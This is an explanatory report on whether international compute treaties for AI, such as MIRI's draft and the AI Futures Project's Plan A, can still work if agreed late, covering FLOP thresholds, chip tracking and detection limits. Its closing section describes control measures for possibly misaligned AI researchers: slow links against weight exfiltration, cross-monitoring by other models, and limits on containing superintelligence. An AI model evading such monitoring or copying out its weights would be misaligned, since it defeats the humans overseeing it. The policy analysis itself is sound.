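# The timing of international AI treaties, and whether a late agreement can still have an effect

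## What a compute treaty limits, and what it means for one to be late

A compute treaty is a proposed international agreement in which states would restrain the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by limiting and monitoring the computer chips used to train it. "Compute" means computing power. No such treaty exists. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two countries would hold talks on the subject by November. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) describes those talks as a confidence-building measure without enforcement or verification, not as arms control.

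Researchers have drafted compute treaties in some detail, but all of them could take effect late. The amount of hardware needed to build an AI system of a given ability falls every year, while governments need years to negotiate a treaty, ratify it and begin inspections. By then, the relevant hardware might be too common to control or too small to find. Whether the treaty would be worthless or only weaker depends on what it limits and what "late" means.

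### Why the proposals control chips

A current AI system consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts little by little. Training requires data, algorithms and computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) explains why computing power is the input governments can most easily control. Large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can withhold them from a buyer much more easily than data, algorithms or finished models. Officials can also count chips and measure what they do, and very few companies can make them.

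*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that monitoring AI chip production is feasible because the supply chain depends on a few companies. The American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90 per cent of the advanced processors inside them, and probably only two or three of its plants can run the manufacturing process that most AI chips use. Those plants depend on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch firm, builds. The paper acknowledges China's emerging supply chain as a caveat.

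A paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) contains the full text of a draft treaty, whose definitions are useful for the rest of this report. The draft aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely. It limits training compute and chip capacity. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Chip capacity is the number of operations a group of chips can perform each second, so it relates to training compute roughly as speed does to distance. It is usually measured in H100-equivalents, and one H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip.

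A compute threshold is an amount of training compute or hardware above which an agreement forbids or monitors an activity. The MIRI draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It also prohibits any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside declared and monitored facilities.

The limit on clusters is meant to make the limit on training enforceable. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running in a fast low-precision format at half their peak speed, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, 100 chips would reach the prohibited level in about four months. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would take 12 days, so it could finish a prohibited run before most inspectorates had scheduled a visit.

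Proposed limits on training compute differ by up to a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds four that name a prohibited level, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. MIRI's limit is the lowest, and developers had already passed it before the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. They chose a low limit partly because nobody can tell in advance what a model of a given size will be able to do, and partly to leave a margin for algorithmic progress.

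Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP five years from now will probably be much more capable than one trained with the same compute today. To keep the same abilities out of reach, the treaty's governing body would have to keep lowering both the FLOP threshold and the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body make urgent changes to these limits for thirty days, after which the United States and China must both agree to keep them. The draft also restricts the research that produces algorithmic progress, which is probably its most contentious provision.

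### Three meanings of "too late"

Writing on AI treaties often uses the phrase "too late" without much explanation. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, advises states against taking smaller steps first, on the grounds that the situation is unlikely to become much clearer "before it's too late". The phrase could refer to at least three different events.

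One way a treaty can be late is that somebody has already trained a dangerous system. The danger then comes from people running the system, which is called inference, and a treaty that controls only training doesn't address it. Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement would then have to cover inference too, with more invasive measures. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors can in principle install slow cables that permit inference and rule out training. But slow cables don't help inspectors tell harmless inference from harmful inference.

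Much would depend on who held the model's weights. If they were in one company's data centre, the authorities could guard them or switch the machines off. Neither step would contain an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights so that anyone with enough hardware can run or modify it. The MIRI draft accordingly does not try to stop people from using models that are already public, and caps only the amount of further training that anyone may give them.

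A separate event occurs when the cluster needed to train a dangerous system becomes smaller than the detection limit, which is the smallest hidden computing facility that inspectors or intelligence agencies could expect to find. For open research, the limit is near 10,000 H100-equivalents when nobody is trying to conceal the facility. Once this happens, a state could build a dangerous system without the others noticing, even if none exists yet, so each state has to take the others' compliance partly on trust. Koopmanschap and Barten use the more general term "enforcement breaking point" for the compute threshold below which a given enforcement measure stops working. Satellite surveillance and the tracking of new chips from the factory may have quite different breaking points, so passing the detection limit disables only some of a treaty's enforcement measures.

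The last event is that ordinary consumer computers suffice. The case for controlling specialised chips then no longer holds, because the relevant hardware is in homes and offices everywhere and does not pass through the narrow supply chain for AI accelerators. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be morally undesirable to try. "Suffice" could refer to running a model or to training one. A laptop may be able to run a system long before it could train the same system from scratch. On the figures above, even a single H100 would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

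These events can fall years apart. If a dangerous system first takes 100,000 H100-equivalents to train, and the requirement then falls threefold a year, a run of the same length would need 10,000 after about two years, 16 after about eight, and a single chip after ten or eleven. The steady rate is an assumption, and one good idea could shorten this timeline by several years. The dangerous system could also shorten it if it were able to do AI research, because better algorithms would make up for restrictions on hardware.

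A treaty can stop people from training a dangerous system, but the computing cluster needed to train one keeps shrinking as long as research continues, even if everyone obeys a ban on training. More efficient chips also make a facility easier to hide, because it draws less electricity for the same performance.

An agreement can therefore be late for one event and early for another. Suppose states sign after one company has trained a dangerous model, but while such training still takes 50,000 chips. They cannot undo the model, but if its weights have not leaked, they can still prevent other companies and countries from making their own. Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would deliberately do something similar. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises it as a plan for the United States and China to agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause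 development in 2035 at about the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. The MIRI draft is meant to stop progress before anyone builds systems that could automate AI research. Plan A's pause would be late by that standard, but it would still come before superintelligence.

### Three dates and one condition

"When the treaty comes" is also ambiguous, because a treaty has several dates. The signing makes the news, but it does not bind a state if the treaty requires ratification. The *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, describes signature as expressing a willingness to continue the process and creating a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. States use the time before ratification to get approval at home and pass the necessary laws.

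Entry into force is the date a treaty becomes legally binding. The text may set a specific day or require a certain number of ratifications first, which makes planning harder. USLegal's *Entry Into Force Law and Legal Definition* gives the example of the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which entered into force in September 1990, on the thirtieth day after the twentieth state had deposited its ratification or accession. Even a treaty between two governments can take years to enter into force. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons in 1991, and it entered into force in 1994.

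Working inspections take even longer. Under the MIRI draft, each party has 120 days from entry into force to locate its chip clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register is only the state's own account, so other states must then check it and search for anything it leaves out.

The date that matters depends on whose behavior is the concern. A law-abiding company will stop a training run once the law forbids it, so the relevant date may be when the treaty and the domestic laws implementing it take effect. A government that intends to cheat has little reason to stop until inspectors can catch it, and it can use the months before then to hide chips.

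With lead time as the period from the start of serious negotiation until an agreement's limits and inspections are working, the timing condition fits on one line:

*start date + lead time < threshold date*

The threshold date is the date of whichever event the agreement has to precede: the first dangerous system, the cluster too small to find, or the sufficient home computer. Every term is uncertain. The start date depends on politics, and the signs do not favor an early one. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from November 2026, reports that the two presidents reached an unwritten understanding on keeping humans in military decisions, but also that President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Older treaties offer precedents for the lead time, but these vary widely.

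The threshold date is the hardest term to estimate. It depends on how much compute a dangerous system initially requires, which nobody knows, and on how fast that amount falls. For hidden clusters, it also depends on what intelligence agencies can find, which they do not publish.

The terms are also not independent of one another. Restrictions on research, if they worked, would push the threshold date back, and inspection methods that were ready before the talks began would shorten the lead time. Meeting the condition means only that an agreement starts in time. Gan's paper is about what happens afterwards, as computing capacity keeps growing during a pause and a party that breaks out in secret needs less and less time to get ahead.

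### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

The threshold date is bound to arrive for some purposes and may hardly matter for others. The policy researcher Helen Toner explains the difference in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, but the cost of reproducing any particular level of performance falls steeply once somebody has reached it.

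A policy with a frontier target applies to the most advanced systems at the time, and so to a few very large computing projects. A fixed-capability target is instead one dangerous ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid or make smallpox in a garage. That ability becomes cheaper to reproduce every year, however expensive it is at first.

Toner illustrates the second situation with a hypothetical in which advances in nuclear technology kept reducing the amount of uranium, and the level of enrichment, needed for a tactical nuclear weapon. At first, governments could manage by tracking large quantities of uranium and watching the advanced enrichment plants. Later, they would have to watch far more people and materials. Eventually, anybody with a large enough plot of land would come under suspicion, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become more invasive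 and less effective. Nuclear technology did not develop this way, which is a reason to be careful about using nuclear treaties as a model for AI. Toner thinks AI does develop this way, and that a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

She limits her argument to terrorists and criminals who misuse AI, and says it does not apply to frontier targets or to the risk of AI systems escaping human control. She considers export controls on chips useless for stopping someone from stacking eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many actors can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips that a frontier model may need.

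A ban on superintelligence would begin with a frontier target and, if algorithmic progress continued under the ban, acquire a fixed-capability one over the years. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so for now the projects that might build one are large and at the frontier. But superintelligence is also a particular level of ability, and algorithmic progress would reduce the compute needed to reach it, as it would for any other capability.

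Scher and colleagues want an agreement working before anyone trains a dangerous system, while the clusters needed for training are still large enough to find. A more relaxed view is that an agreement can miss that date and still restrain the largest projects, because they will still need enough chips to be noticed. Toner's remarks on the frontier and Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis both offer some support for this view. For misuse, Toner proposes accepting that dangerous abilities will spread and building defences during what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between their first appearance and their wide availability.

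## The case for agreeing before the threshold is crossed

Supporters of an early agreement argue that limiting AI training too soon is a smaller mistake than limiting it too late. States that act sooner than necessary lose some useful technology for a while but can raise the limit later, whereas those that wait too long may no longer be able to enforce any limit. Scher and colleagues think waiting too long is so much worse that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. One can therefore accept their case without agreeing with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everybody.

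They also doubt that a partial halt would gain much time. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused and everyone else continued, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. This complicates the argument for urgency, because an agreement that covers nearly every country usually takes longer to arrange than one between two. They reply that Washington and Beijing together have enough influence to bring in almost all the others.

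### What sixteen chips can do

A worked example shows how the MIRI draft's limits on training (monitored from 10²² FLOP, prohibited above 10²⁴) fit together with its limit of 16 H100-equivalents on undeclared clusters. One H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format that the draft uses as its standard. Real training runs fall well short of that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. If they manage 40 per cent of it, sixteen chips perform

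16 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

At that rate, somebody with an unmonitored cluster would reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, in about 18 days. They would have to keep the machines running a hundred times as long, or about five years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the prohibition begins.

Scher and colleagues give shorter times, a week and two years, because they assume 50 per cent of peak speed and an 8-bit format, which the H100 handles twice as fast. Their figures are safer for designing a treaty, because a cheat would choose the faster format and the draft counts 8-bit operations in full.

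The limit of 16 is a guess, which the draft acknowledges is true of most of its numbers. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given a few months before the paper appeared, Scher (2025) put the limit at eight. The treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets it at 16, which is, according to a footnote, twice what the book calls clearly safe. Scher and colleagues say that the limit may have to return to eight.

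A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Many of those models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP in training, so a fairly small amount of extra training might make them dangerous. Sixteen chips would need about six months to reach the 10²³ limit on the 40 per cent assumption.

Developers training in the monitored range would have to show inspectors their code and data and use only techniques from an approved list. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to agree in writing before the run began. The treaty in Yudkowsky and Soares's book has a more lenient approval rule, under which a developer could go ahead if the treaty's agency did not reply within thirty days or ask for more time.

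### Four reasons not to wait

Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Scher compares continued development to driving towards a cliff in fog, knowing that the edge is getting closer but not where it is. He and his colleagues would rather limit dangerous abilities directly, but they propose limiting compute instead because officials can measure it before training. The uncertainty is a good reason to leave a safety margin, but it doesn't establish how wide the margin should be. Dozens of models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by 2025 without a catastrophe, which suggests that the proposed limit is some way below the point of danger, as MIRI intends.

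A second reason to agree early is that inference is hard to monitor. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors must find out what people are using it to do, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than finding large training runs. Some companies already watch for users who want help with biological weapons, but nobody knows how much this monitoring misses or whether it would still work on more capable systems. The draft can leave inference mostly unregulated because in August 2025 MIRI judged that running existing models could not do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. That assumption will probably become outdated sooner than any other in the case.

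The most troublesome model would be one that could do AI research. It would speed up algorithmic progress and defeat the usual ways of checking a research ban. Scher notes that inspectors can interview human researchers and track where they work. If AI systems did most of the research, inspectors would need to know whether anyone anywhere was using one for banned research.

There are more chips to find every year. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total, so they disagree with people who say old chips hardly matter because new ones will soon make up most of the world's computing power.

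MIRI's timetable for finding chip clusters leaves little slack. Authorities would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, those above 100 by the hundredth, and the remainder within two years. Each deadline is roughly when, on MIRI's assumptions, a hidden cluster of that size could finish a prohibited run: about one day for 10,000 chips, 117 days for 100 and two years for 16. (The two-year deadline is much later than the 120 days that the draft treaty allows.) If better algorithms cut the compute requirement to a third, a hidden cluster could train an equally capable model in a third of the time. The authorities would then have to work three times as fast, and they would have more chips to find.

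The last reason concerns secret state facilities. Scher and colleagues think that large ones probably don't exist yet, but that governments will have more reason to build them as they come to see superintelligence as a strategic matter. Scher adds that the treaty could itself prompt them to build some. A government that expects inspectors in a year can use that time to hide some of its chips. This is as much an argument for short negotiations as for early ones, because five years of public talks would give governments that long to prepare. The paper therefore advises states to start locating each other's chips through intelligence work before any agreement takes effect.

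The spread of chips and the building of secret sites gradually weaken any agreement, so a state that signs a year late gets a somewhat worse one. But once a dangerous model's weights have leaked, no later treaty can recall them. The claim that delay rules out a treaty altogether depends mainly on that case.

### Why the draft restricts research

Scher and colleagues describe three ways in which research could undo a limit on compute. The most predictable is steady algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute requirement by about a factor of three a year. The second is a sudden jump. The transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the requirement by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' worth of progress at once, and another such jump might come with little warning. The third is that researchers might develop an approach quite unlike today's that needs far less computing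 power, in which case, Scher and colleagues concede, the agreement would not hold.

The draft therefore restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on ways of spreading a training run over many small sites, and on more efficient chips. A technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to monitor. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or materials science, could continue. The treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would go further and restrict anything that made frontier AI more efficient, even if only to use, as well as all research on approaches to AI outside machine learning.

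Scher calls the idea of banning AI research "only a little crazy", because governments have restricted research in other fields. Under a 1946 US law, for example, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it. That precedent is shaky, though, because in 1979 the US government dropped a case that might have settled whether the rule violates the right to free speech.

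Verifying compliance with a ban on AI research would be harder than passing the ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work, so inspectors could interview a good share of them. Inspectors could also place auditors inside former AI companies. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues list the research ban among the plan's weak points. The authorities would probably notice a big secret project with many staff and chips. They might well miss a few people looking for a new approach on ordinary computers, and a success by such a group would damage the treaty most.

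Scher and colleagues write that the agreement would probably be sufficient "if implemented soon", but that the technical situation could deteriorate if governments delay. They point to OpenAI's o-series models, which gain ability by doing more computation while answering a question, and so weaken the link between the size of a training run and what the finished system can do. A 2026 conference version of the paper repeats the assessment unchanged.

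Neither version defines "soon." The closest thing to a date is a range of forecasts, from 2028 to 2033, for when AI might be able to automate AI research, which the agreement is meant to forestall.

### Low limits and high ones

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives 10²⁷ FLOP as an example of where to stop, which is at the opposite end of the proposed range from MIRI's limit. Governments have also set thresholds, but for milder purposes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes two. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. A US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, required developers to notify the government of models above 10²⁶ FLOP and to test them.

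The last column of the table gives the number of H100s needed to reach each level in a year, running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit speed.

| Training compute (FLOP) | What the rule does | H100s needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft prohibits training above it | 80 |
| 10²⁵ | EU law presumes systemic risk | 800 |
| 10²⁶ | 2023 US order required notification and testing | 8,000 |
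| 10²⁷ | Aguirre's example prohibits training above it | 80,000 |

A lower limit delays the point at which a developer can train a dangerous system without breaking the rules. Suppose that such a system would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train with today's methods. Under Aguirre's limit, a developer could train a slightly more efficient version almost immediately. Under MIRI's, algorithms would have to become a thousand times more efficient first. If efficiency tripled every year, this would take a little over six years, even if the research ban failed completely. Each tenfold reduction in the limit adds about two years.

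A stricter limit gives more warning of technical change, but one drawback is that it is easier to violate in secret. To break a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, a state would have to hide 80,000 chips, and Scher and colleagues think facilities of about that size are easy to find. To break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have to hide only 80 chips, and they say that finding clusters may become quite difficult below 100.

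The prohibition would also restrict more ordinary uses of AI, because it would apply at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the training compute at which European law presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using these two models, but nobody could lawfully train another with that much compute.

Aguirre's proposal includes a limit on running AI, which the MIRI draft lacks. He sets it at 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the output of 100,000 H100s at full rated speed. Inspectors could enforce this cap without judging what each model is being asked to do, and it would restrain a project that needed a vast number of AI workers at once. But it would not stop someone from using a dangerous model on a smaller scale.

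A treaty could also build its limits into the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes tamper-proof caps on the number of operations, together with licences that a chip can check offline. Scher and colleagues would welcome such devices, but in late 2025 they thought sufficiently secure ones would take another two to five years to develop. Waiting would help in this one respect, since a treaty signed in 2030 might have better tools than one signed today. Scher and colleagues' draft instead starts with on-site inspectors and has the technical body develop the devices while the limits are already in force.

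### Objections and replies

One objection is that conservative limits would forbid a lot of harmless work. The draft treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs to exclude things like spellcheckers, and they list the loss of beneficial AI among the plan's drawbacks. They reply that the draft makes exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, some of which could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, and that people could keep using existing models. These provisions reduce the loss but don't eliminate it. If dangerous systems turn out to need 10²⁸ FLOP, the treaty will have needlessly held back useful general-purpose models for years.

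A sudden improvement in AI methods is a more serious problem, because it could defeat even a treaty that was agreed in time. After one improvement as large as the transformer, sixteen chips could do in about eight months what had taken them five years, and after a second they would need five weeks. The paper relies on monitored training runs to regularly show the technical body what a given amount of compute can achieve. If the results were alarming, its head could use the emergency power to lower the limits. But this works only if the discovery appears in a declared run, and either the United States or China could let the change lapse. The treaty in Yudkowsky and Soares's book would let a majority of a 15-member council decide, so no single country could veto the change, but the two governments that matter most would probably be less willing to accept it.

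None of this favours waiting, because an unexpected discovery does more harm to a treaty that has lost most of its margin than to one that still has several years of it.

The political objection is that governments seldom make large sacrifices before they have seen the harm. Scher and colleagues agree that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to stop. Scher also warns against relying too much on earlier successes. The market for the chemicals banned under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, was worth around $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion in 2025. Comparing a whole market with one company's share value exaggerates the difference, but giving up AI would clearly be more expensive.

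MIRI does not want to depend on a limited accident to change minds while there is still time to act, because it expects the hardest problems of controlling AI to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. It also doubts that defensive technology alone would be enough. Scher and colleagues instead want a worked-out text ready for when political leaders become alarmed, and a series of smaller steps in the meantime.

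An appendix sketches these steps as one possible path. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and some tracking of chips. The talks the two countries agreed to in September 2026 would fit at about this point. The next stage would add secure lines between officials, yearly confidential reports on the most consequential AI systems, and advance notice of large training runs. The two sides would then negotiate the limits and try out inspection methods on each other. The full agreement would begin only in the fourth stage. The remaining stages cover the research and preparation needed before anyone can build superintelligence safely.

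Staging makes the plan more believable politically, and the early work on tracking and inspection should shorten the later negotiations. But staging fits less well with the argument against waiting, because training could continue through the first three stages and governments would have plenty of notice that inspectors were coming. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their timetable for registering chips, warning that a phased approach might give states more chances to hide them. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against smaller first steps altogether. The appendix puts no dates on its stages, so it is unclear whether the fourth would begin before AI systems could automate AI research.

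## The case that a late agreement still restrains the largest projects

Supporters of a late agreement argue that AI will pass several dangerous levels, and that a treaty too late for one can still be in time for the next. Suppose that training a system able to help a novice make a pathogen takes 10,000 H100-equivalents today, that training a superintelligence would take a million, and that both requirements fall threefold a year. A treaty that took effect in three years would be much too late to keep the pathogen system rare, because about 370 chips would then be enough to train one. But training a superintelligence would take more than 10,000 chips, about the smallest number that open research can find, for another four years, so the same treaty would be a year early for superintelligence.

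Nobody knows the real figures, and the two levels could be so close together that a treaty would come too late for both. The argument holds only if there is some distance between them and reason to think that a treaty could still restrain anybody after the first level had passed.

### How a late treaty could still help

The most capable systems need the largest clusters, so a treaty aimed at the frontier can work even after an older capability has spread. Toner rejects nonproliferation as an answer to misuse but leaves this possibility open. She thinks firmware features in chips could help the United States and China check each other's compliance, although these features need much more technical work and she expects them to do little against terrorists.

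The link between chips and capability could break if AI systems took over AI research and sped up algorithmic progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, said in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that his median estimate for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028 (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). But the automated researchers would also run on chips, so the owners of the largest clusters would probably gain the most at first. A treaty would face a bigger problem later, when the improved algorithms leaked to people with small clusters.

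States can also control new chips at almost any date. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips from prohibited work, keeping new chips inside the monitoring system, and finding hidden chips. They expect only the search for hidden chips to become unworkable as the compute needed for a violation falls. New chips will still come from a few factories, and only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory they use. In the worst case, states could halt production. If a treaty began in 2032, states would have lost track of some chips sold before then, but they could still control those made afterwards.

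This control would weaken somewhat over time. Thieves have more reason to steal a small shipment if a small shipment is enough. A factory simple enough to hide might eventually make adequate chips, although Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors would find such a factory more easily than the clusters it supplied. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility and leaves out consumer chips.

Chips already in hiding would remain a danger even as some break down and newer ones outperform them, because wear is much too slow to offset rapid progress in algorithms. If a tenth of a hidden cluster failed each year, about 35 per cent of it would be left after ten years. But if algorithms improved threefold a year, each surviving chip would then do the work of about 59,000 original ones in training a system of a given ability. At that rate of improvement, the cluster would become less dangerous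 only if more than two-thirds of its remaining chips failed every year, or if the treaty slowed research as well.

A late agreement can make it harder for a rival with hidden chips to overtake the legal projects, provided those projects are allowed to keep growing. *Introducing Plan A*, a 2026 blog post by a contributor to the AI Futures Project's proposal, reports the group's estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, which leaves 1.5 per cent hidden. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research group Forethought, says that under Plan A the world's stock of computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. A hidden stock that stayed the same size would therefore shrink to about 0.015 per cent of the total by 2033 and 0.00015 per cent by 2040. Its owner might still build something dangerous,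 but would find it hard to get ahead of the legal projects. A treaty that froze all AI hardware would not have this advantage, because the legal projects would stop growing too.

A late treaty might also keep the number of capable developers small. If each developer had an independent 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one within ten years would be 26 per cent with three developers and 95 per cent with thirty. The risks are probably not independent, and three companies in a race may be more reckless than thirty under inspection. People who fear a concentration of power also have reason to want more developers. Plan A deliberately gives up some of this benefit, because it would let other companies and countries catch up with the leaders.

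Lastly, a cap on hardware can stop growth even if it cannot undo what exists. Someone who has a dangerous model but few chips can run only a limited number of copies and cannot train a much larger successor. However, Toner mentions that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, and a cap would not prevent that.

The table gives a judgement of how well each mechanism would work after each of the three events that "too late" can mean.

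| Mechanism | Somebody has trained a dangerous system | The cluster needed to train it is too small to find | Consumer computers are enough to train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest projects remain visible | Works against more capable systems | Works while more capable systems need large clusters | Works only if a still more dangerous level lies far beyond consumer hardware |
| Control of new AI chips | Works | Works for chips made after the treaty | Fails, because people can use other chips |
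| Hidden chips wear out or fall behind | Helps if legal projects keep growing | Helps against a race, not against a fixed danger | Fails |
| Fewer capable developers | Works if the weights are secret | Works partly | Fails |
| Cap on further growth | Works on successors | Limits the scale of secret projects | Has little effect |

Published weights are the main exception to the first column, because a treaty could restrain only later models. Under Plan A, companies would publish their research methods but not their model weights, so customers could use a model but could not remove its training to refuse harmful requests. Kokotajlo says his group's answer to terrorism combines those refusals with heavy investment in defences, and he calls it less satisfying than the rest of the plan.

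Consumer computers weaken this case the most. If they can only run a dangerous model, a treaty can still prevent the training of better ones. Once they can train such a model, the treaty can help only if there are more dangerous systems that they can't train.

### Plan A's timetable

Plan A is the most detailed proposal for an agreement that comes late by MIRI's standards. The accompanying announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. The authors put the chance that something like it will happen at 5 to 20 per cent. Axios' *First look* (2026) names Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen among the plan's six authors and notes that Vice President JD Vance read the group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI development ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

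In the new scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. The United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, when AI is close to automating AI research. From about 2030, the two countries hold back software improvements but keep building chips, so most progress comes from larger training runs. They enforce a capability ceiling and raise it together until a five-year pause begins in 2035. *Introducing Plan A* describes using the expert-level systems for about ten years, twice as long as these dates allow. The pause could continue indefinitely if researchers had not solved the safety problem.

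The two governments would start by taking joint control of new chips. They would also trace existing ones through customer records and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other government could audit. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. 80,000 Hours estimates that it would cost several billion dollars at first, then add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. Other countries with large AI programmes or important parts of the chip supply chain would join over the next year or two.

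The "slowdown" would still be extremely fast by ordinary standards. In the scenario, economic output grows by about 85 per cent between 2032 and 2033, and only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037. Kokotajlo describes expert-level AI as weak enough to control but strong enough to bring most of the economic benefits, so governments that stopped there would give up much less than under an early halt. If the growth forecast is right, this is an important political advantage of pausing late.

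The plan also has a deadline. *Introducing Plan A*, whose author speaks only for himself, gives three reasons not to pause for fifty years. First, arms agreements tend to collapse. The post cites New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years. Second, the hidden 1.5 per cent of chips could produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, after somewhat more than a decade. Third, training a dangerous system will eventually require no more hardware than a university might own, and states that distrust each other could not then make a reliable deal.

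So even the best-known plan for acting late depends on finishing before the hardware becomes too small to find. Gan tests whether the plan's pause could last that long.

### Pausing close to the danger

The AI Futures Project would let development continue past the point at which MIRI would stop it, because a year of pause should improve safety more when better models can help with the work. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers would probably need more than a decade to align a superintelligence, which means making sure it shares human values. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers of human ability, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, would do the work in a few years.

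The argument depends partly on how long an agreement can last. Suppose alignment requires 100 units of research, and people complete 5 units a year alone or 25 with expert-level AI. An early pause, before such AI exists, would have to last twenty years, and a late one, after it exists, would have to last four. If the agreement will probably collapse after ten years, only the late pause leaves enough time. But having expert-level AI is dangerous. At a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, the total risk over those four years would be about 11 per cent. Somebody who thinks an early pause could last twenty years has good reason to prefer it.

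Kokotajlo accepts this. He says he might switch to advocating a complete shutdown, which his group calls Plan S, if it proved more feasible and stable than Plan A. But he expects a shutdown to break down at some point, after which development would resume at full speed. He also worries that a secret project would eventually overtake a world that had stopped development. Under Plan A, the legal projects could adjust their speed to stay ahead of a secret project, although they would have to be careful because it would probably copy much of their work.

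Using AI to make AI safe is awkwardly circular, because people would need to trust the AIs doing the safety research before relying on their results. Plan A tries to solve this by keeping the AIs under control even if their goals are wrong. They would work in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. Models from other companies and countries would monitor them and report anything suspicious to people, and security teams would keep testing the defences. *Introducing Plan A* concedes that these measures would not contain a true superintelligence.

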